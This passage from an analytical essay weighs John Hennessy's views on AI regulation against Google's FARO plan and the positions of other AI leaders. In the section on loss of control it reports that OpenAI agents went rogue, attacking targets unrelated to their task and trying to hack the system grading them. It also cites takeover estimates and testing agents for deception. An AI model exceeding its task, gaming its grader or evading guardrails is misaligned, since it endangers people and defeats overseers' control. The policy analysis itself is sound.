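He also says leaders have a duty to guard against misuse and unintended harm "through active oversight". He is addressing the future leaders in his scholarship program, who could go on to run companies, universities or government departments. Hennessy does not specify whether he means oversight by a minister, who can make rules for a whole industry, or by a chief executive, who oversees only one company and can stop when it becomes expensive.

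The essay is a short message of encouragement, so these omissions do not show that he had changed his mind about the gaps. But they leave his signature on the paper as the only evidence that he supports most of the specific new rules, whereas he has argued in his own name for applying existing law.

### The comparison with cars

The best clue to his later thinking is a comparison with cars. According to the show notes from the podcast The Brand Called You, his April 2026 conversation covered the need for "balanced regulation" (the host's phrase), similar to the evolution of car safety. Hennessy probably made the comparison himself, since it also appears in the paper he signed, but the notes do not show which part of the history of car safety he had in mind.

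In the paper, Cuéllar and colleagues recall that governments helped the car industry in the first half of the 20th century by building roads, putting up traffic lights and licensing drivers. They write that in the 1960s the United States created agencies that set industry-wide safety and emissions standards, which individual manufacturers might have struggled to do on their own. The dates are slightly off, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency took their present form in 1970, though Congress passed the main safety law in 1966 and the first federal standards under it took effect in 1968.

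Ford introduced its moving assembly line in 1913, more than half a century before Congress mandated safety standards for cars. In between, the country relied on existing law to deal with unsafe cars. In 1916 New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer, and courts elsewhere gradually followed. Lawsuits did not make cars safe enough. About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads by 1966, when Congress responded with the mandatory standards.

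This history still offers some support for waiting to regulate. Regulators in 1913 knew little about how people die in crashes, and early standards might have locked in bad designs. The authors say that a technology's side effects are often hard to predict until people use it widely, and give social networking as their main example. However, they also want governments to keep pace with AI or, better, get ahead of it, and car regulators did neither with cars.

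The comparison therefore supports binding rules more than patience, as does the paper's explanation of why the standards were necessary. A manufacturer that spends more on safety than its rivals may lose sales to them, and a rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. AI companies face similar competitive pressure. The paper nevertheless uses the history to argue for a partnership between government and industry, which is weaker than what Congress chose.

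The American system for cars also shows that the government can set binding rules without licensing each product. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and the government can test cars after they go on sale and order recalls. Something similar could work for an AI product that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw, but it would not work for open-weight models.

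### Export controls and public money

Hennessy has been more specific about export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries such as China. When The Stanford Review asked whether they were the right way to ensure long-term American leadership, he called them "good as a short-term measure" but said that in the long term they encourage others to innovate and eventually try to close the gap.

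He was answering a question about industrial competition, so this is weak evidence of what he thinks about controls as protection against misuse. A measure that works only briefly could still be worth having if it keeps dangerous capabilities from an adversary during a few critical years. His objection is much stronger when the aim is to lead the chip industry for decades.

He is more enthusiastic about public spending. In the same interview he called the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, "a step in the right direction". He also backed efforts by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to win federal money for academic computing. At the 2025 conference he called cuts to university research part of "a major mistake", according to TMTPOST. He has defended investment in his own words more often than any of the paper's other six principles. As a professor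 and former university president, he also has an obvious interest in it.

### Particular laws

Hennessy has no known public position on any particular AI regulation bill, the EU's AI Act, licensing AI developers or mandatory testing before release. The paper disfavors comprehensive schemes that would regulate AI "in every context", which weighs against a general license for all AI systems but is compatible with a license for a handful of frontier models.

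The paper mentions a California law against publishing deepfakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election, without praising or criticizing it. In 2024, 228 people, including professors at Stanford and Berkeley, signed an *Open Letter* asking California's governor to veto SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Hennessy did not sign, but neither did many other people with strong views on the bill, so this does not suggest that he supported it.

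His co-author Jeff Dean went further in July 2026, joining more than 200 economists and technology figures in urging policymakers to build institutions to steer AI toward benefiting humanity. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*, also named Eric Schmidt as a signatory. She did not mention Hennessy, but she named only a few signatories.

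## How his position compares with Alphabet's and other AI leaders'

Hennessy's position is closest to the one Google held in 2024. Since then, Google has proposed a new regulator for frontier models, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for slower AI development. Hennessy is not known to have commented publicly on these proposals. His last detailed text on regulation dates from December 2024, so some of the apparent disagreement may be due only to timing.

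### Whether existing law covers most cases

Sundar Pichai told CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that people who make harmful deepfake videos should face legal consequences. But The Washington Post reported that June that Google was resisting calls for a new AI regulator. In *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity* (October 2024), Walker recommended finding and filling the gaps in existing rules. Cuéllar, Hennessy and their co-authors proposed almost exactly the same approach two months later.

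Google still takes this view of most AI. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, its white paper from June 2026, argues that existing laws, with some amendments, can deal with chatbots and other widely used products. It also asks Congress to require AI services to watermark what they generate and to ban chatbots from offering game-like rewards to minors. These requests are more specific than most of the 2024 paper, although a watermark requirement would be a small burden for Google, which already has a watermark called SynthID.

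Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that by dividing AI into two classes, Google helps decide which harms get special attention. A mortgage lender's model, for example, would probably fall well below the frontier. If it unfairly rejected Black applicants, they would have to rely on existing laws, however much safer the new regulator made frontier models.

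Other AI leaders disagree less about everyday uses of AI than their speeches suggest. Demis Hassabis wants to keep existing rules for driving, medicine and other sectors and have independent tests of powerful models, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). Dario Amodei, who wants much stricter rules for frontier models, worries that regulators will be too slow to approve the drugs and other products that AI helps create. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that drug agencies prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments.

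The companies have disagreed more over state laws. In 2024 Google and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it later supported SB 53 in California and similar laws in New York and Illinois. By late 2025 Pichai was arguing for one national framework instead of a different law in each state. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would have federal law override state laws on the same frontier risks.

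A carelessly drafted national framework could weaken the approach of applying existing law first. Most tort law is state law, so a broad federal override could block some of the lawsuits that Cuéllar and colleagues rely on. OpenAI's version is narrower.

The venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes creating any AI regulator. He calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that models would wait in long queues for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. Delay is a drawback, but it depends on how many models need approval, and a regulator that tested only a few frontier models a year would not need long queues. Cuéllar and colleagues also reject the hands-off approach.

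### How Google's industry body would work

Google calls its proposed regulator a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The main precedent is FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The industry would fund FARO, and a federal agency such as the Commerce Department would supervise it. Its board would include independent directors and company representatives. Google argues that a private body could pay enough to hire AI experts and could change its standards faster than Congress can change laws.

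A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first, FARO could define such a model as one that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Google considers this a poor measure of danger because a small model can be highly capable. It wants to replace this threshold with tests of whether a model can seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

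Each member would publish its own safety framework, including how it tests for dangerous abilities and protects unreleased models from theft. An outside auditor would check once a year whether the member had followed its framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the member would also attest to FARO that it had done so. Auditors would test the models themselves only after FARO had developed technical standards.

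The first stage would therefore mostly test whether companies keep their promises. A company could write a weak framework, follow it perfectly and pass. It would also get a chance to correct problems before the auditor finished the report, and the report would go to FARO in confidence. Secrecy makes sense for details of how to break into a power grid, but it would keep the public from learning which companies had performed badly.

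In July, Google's Kent Walker defended the plan as "light-touch regulation" in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast interview by Frazier and Walker (2026). He said FARO would complement testing by the government's national laboratories and classified agencies. He also wanted regulators to judge what models do and leave developers free to decide how to build them.

Google presents its proposal as a middle course, as Cuéllar and colleagues did theirs in the 2024 paper. Both plans would apply existing law to most uses of AI and have government and industry work out standards together. FARO could also supply the detailed auditing procedures that Cuéllar and colleagues found missing from existing frameworks. But it goes further than their partnership, because it would be a permanent body with power to enforce rules on its members. They wanted safety testing mainly for AI in places such as power grids, whereas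 FARO would oversee frontier models whether or not anyone planned to use them there. They also wanted assessments of AI's effects made public, which fits poorly with confidential audits. Because of these differences, Hennessy's signature on the paper is not an endorsement of FARO.

### Who could stop a release

Hassabis published a stricter plan on July 14, while he was still DeepMind's chief executive. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that would test the models themselves from the start. Companies would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Independent members would hold a majority on the board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for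 U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios calls the text a personal manifesto, so its stronger demands are not necessarily Alphabet's policy.

Amodei had asked for a testing regime as early as July 2023, when he warned a Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. He now wants the law to require tests by a government agency or an approved private organization, modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The government could then block or reverse a model's release, but only if the model posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. He also wants protections against political favoritism.

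Sam Altman has changed his position more than the others. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models. Two years later, he told senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. In June 2026, he planned to lobby against requiring government approval for new models and to seek more money for the Commerce Department's voluntary testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). The evaluator could not block a release under the blueprint OpenAI published that week, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

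Altman's position changed again within two months. After two OpenAI agents went rogue, he said during a visit to Congress on July 29 that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). In September he said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). He also backed independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. His support for slowing development by law is hard to reconcile with his opposition in June to mandatory approval.

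Suppose testers find, a month before release, that a new model can break into most hospital networks. Under Amodei's plan, the government could forbid the release. Under Hassabis's, the company could ignore the result at first, but could not deploy the model in the United States once the tests became mandatory. OpenAI's evaluator could warn people but not stop the company. Under Google's plan, the company would give the government early access and attest that it had followed its own safety framework, but Google does not say who could forbid the release. Cuéllar and colleagues want countries to reduce this kind of risk, but also do not say who could stop the model.

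The industry-funded design has support in Washington. In July, the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. The three compare companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They want funding from outside the industry for writing the standards, and public-interest institutions to do the testing. They would also tie the companies' funding to guaranteed access, so a company could not withdraw a model from testing when the results looked bad.

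Guaranteed access may matter more than who sits on the board. Even a completely independent evaluator can learn very little if the company chooses which version the evaluator may test and for how long. The same applies to the audits in the 2024 paper, which focuses more on the auditor's expertise and methods than on the power to demand access.

### Loss of control as a matter for policy now

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton signed it. Hennessy and Pichai are not among the known signatories. People had many different reasons for not signing, so this does not show that Hennessy rejected the statement.

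The three who signed now treat loss of control as a policy problem. Amodei wants to slow AI development mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors and because a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimates that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet in 6 to 12 months. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, so they can examine a model's training as well as the finished model.

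On November 30, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), asking for a law with speed limits on AI that improves AI. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Parekh in *AI* (2026). Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The difference illustrates the argument for binding rules that Cuéllar and colleagues drew from car safety.

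Hassabis would have his standards body test AI agents for deception and attempts to get around guardrails. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. He told a Stanford audience in May that humanity had "little margin for error" over the next decade. In the transcript published by McDowell (2026), he describes competition between companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all the companies took more time, but each gains by releasing first.

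Google's white paper is much closer to Hennessy's approach. It would define frontier models by capabilities related to weapons and cyberattacks, which are mainly forms of misuse, and not by a model's ability to escape human control. When Frazier asked Walker about an emergency "kill switch", Walker answered that the goal should be to build safe models and never need one. That is a good goal, but his answer does not cover what to do if a company fails to meet it.

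Hennessy made his dismissive remark about an AI takeover in 2023, so it would be unfair to compare it directly with what others wrote after the incidents of 2026. Even Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. The remark shows that Hennessy was less alarmed that year than the statement's signatories, but not how he would answer them now.

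### How much depends on international agreement

Hassabis wants the United States to act first and hopes that its standards body will lead to shared international standards. Google has a similar plan. Other governments would accept models that FARO had approved, and the United States would accept models that they had approved. This would save companies from repeating tests in every country. But Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to be reluctant to accept the judgment of a body that American companies fund, and they want allied governments to have seats on it.

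Amodei relies more on restricting China than Hennessy does. He wants democratic countries to coordinate first and then seek a safety agreement with China, while keeping export controls on advanced chips. Hennessy supports the controls only for the short term. The two views are compatible if the dangerous period is brief, since Amodei mainly wants time to make AI safer.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even Amodei relies too little on diplomacy. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. His conclusion depends on how hard it is to make highly capable AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly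 reduce the danger, and nobody has shown which of them is right.

Cuéllar and colleagues give international bodies a narrower role, such as holding deepfake detectors and finding ways to keep adversaries from using AI to design weapons. A country can apply its own fraud or discrimination law without China's agreement, so most of the paper's approach needs little diplomacy. Open-weight models are its weak point, because anyone can download them from a country with looser rules.

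### What Alphabet's board told shareholders

Shareholders have also asked Alphabet to do more about some of the risks Hennessy describes. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that the company report on the risks of misinformation and disinformation from generative AI. Other shareholders wanted the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter to state that the committee is responsible for overseeing AI. Shareholders also proposed an assessment of how AI-driven targeted advertising affects human rights.

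The board recommended voting against all three, arguing that Alphabet's existing policies, public reports and oversight were enough. All three failed, and the misinformation proposal received a little under a fifth of the votes. Shareholders brought the advertising proposal back in 2025, and it failed again.

The low totals are a poor measure of what ordinary investors wanted. Page and Brin now hold 52.7% of the votes, so a proposal they both oppose cannot win more than 47.3%. With that split, such a proposal that won 18% of all votes would have about 38% of the votes the founders do not control.

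The board makes these recommendations as a whole. Hennessy heads the committee that evaluates shareholder proposals, but Alphabet does not publish how individual directors voted on the recommendations. A director could also worry about disinformation and still think another annual report would do little to reduce it. Still, the board's case for relying on the company's existing reports is less convincing when the company chooses what to disclose.

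### The conflict of interest

Hennessy has a stake in Alphabet, and relying on existing law first suits a large AI developer. It creates few new obligations before a product goes on sale, and the developer can afford good lawyers if someone sues afterwards. The paper's vagueness about who would enforce the new rules also helps such a company. On this reading, Hennessy supports regulation that would reassure the public without slowing Google down.

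But supporting strict rules can also be profitable. Doescher argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (2026) that Anthropic needs AI to remain an industry with very few competitors. Safety tests that Anthropic or Google could easily afford might keep a smaller rival out of the market. If a company can gain from both weak and strict rules, its interest is a reason to examine its arguments carefully, but does not make them wrong.

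The other reading is that Hennessy believes what he signed. The six co-authors without a position at Google or Alphabet accepted the same recommendations, though half of them had ties to other AI companies. Many lawyers and economists also think governments should regulate harmful uses of a technology before they regulate the technology itself. However, the nine authors chose to work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

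Some of Hennessy's statements do not fit the self-interested reading well. He signed a warning about companies that sell influence over AI answers, although Google could make money that way. He has also repeatedly raised the question of paying the people whose work trains AI models. Google's white paper treats training on public data as fair use, so copyright law would not require payment. It favors arrangements worked out between the industry and creators. Hennessy has not called for a law to make Google pay, so this is a difference in emphasis more than an open disagreement.

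Google had published its version of the existing-law-first approach by June 2024, while Hennessy and his co-authors were still working on their paper. He could have absorbed the company's view, or he and Google's executives could have reached the same view from similar experience, and the timing does not show which. His views from before he joined Google's board offer no useful comparison, because governments did not consider regulating language models until long afterward.

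Better evidence would come from a case where his principles clearly conflict with Alphabet's interests. If he publicly supported mandatory tests that Google opposed, or a rule that made Google pay creators, self-interest would be a much less plausible explanation for his views. It would become more plausible if he adopted each new company position soon after Google announced it and gave no reasons of his own. Board minutes could show whether he argues for stricter safeguards in private. His statements about regulation after he leaves the board and sells his stock could also be useful evidence.
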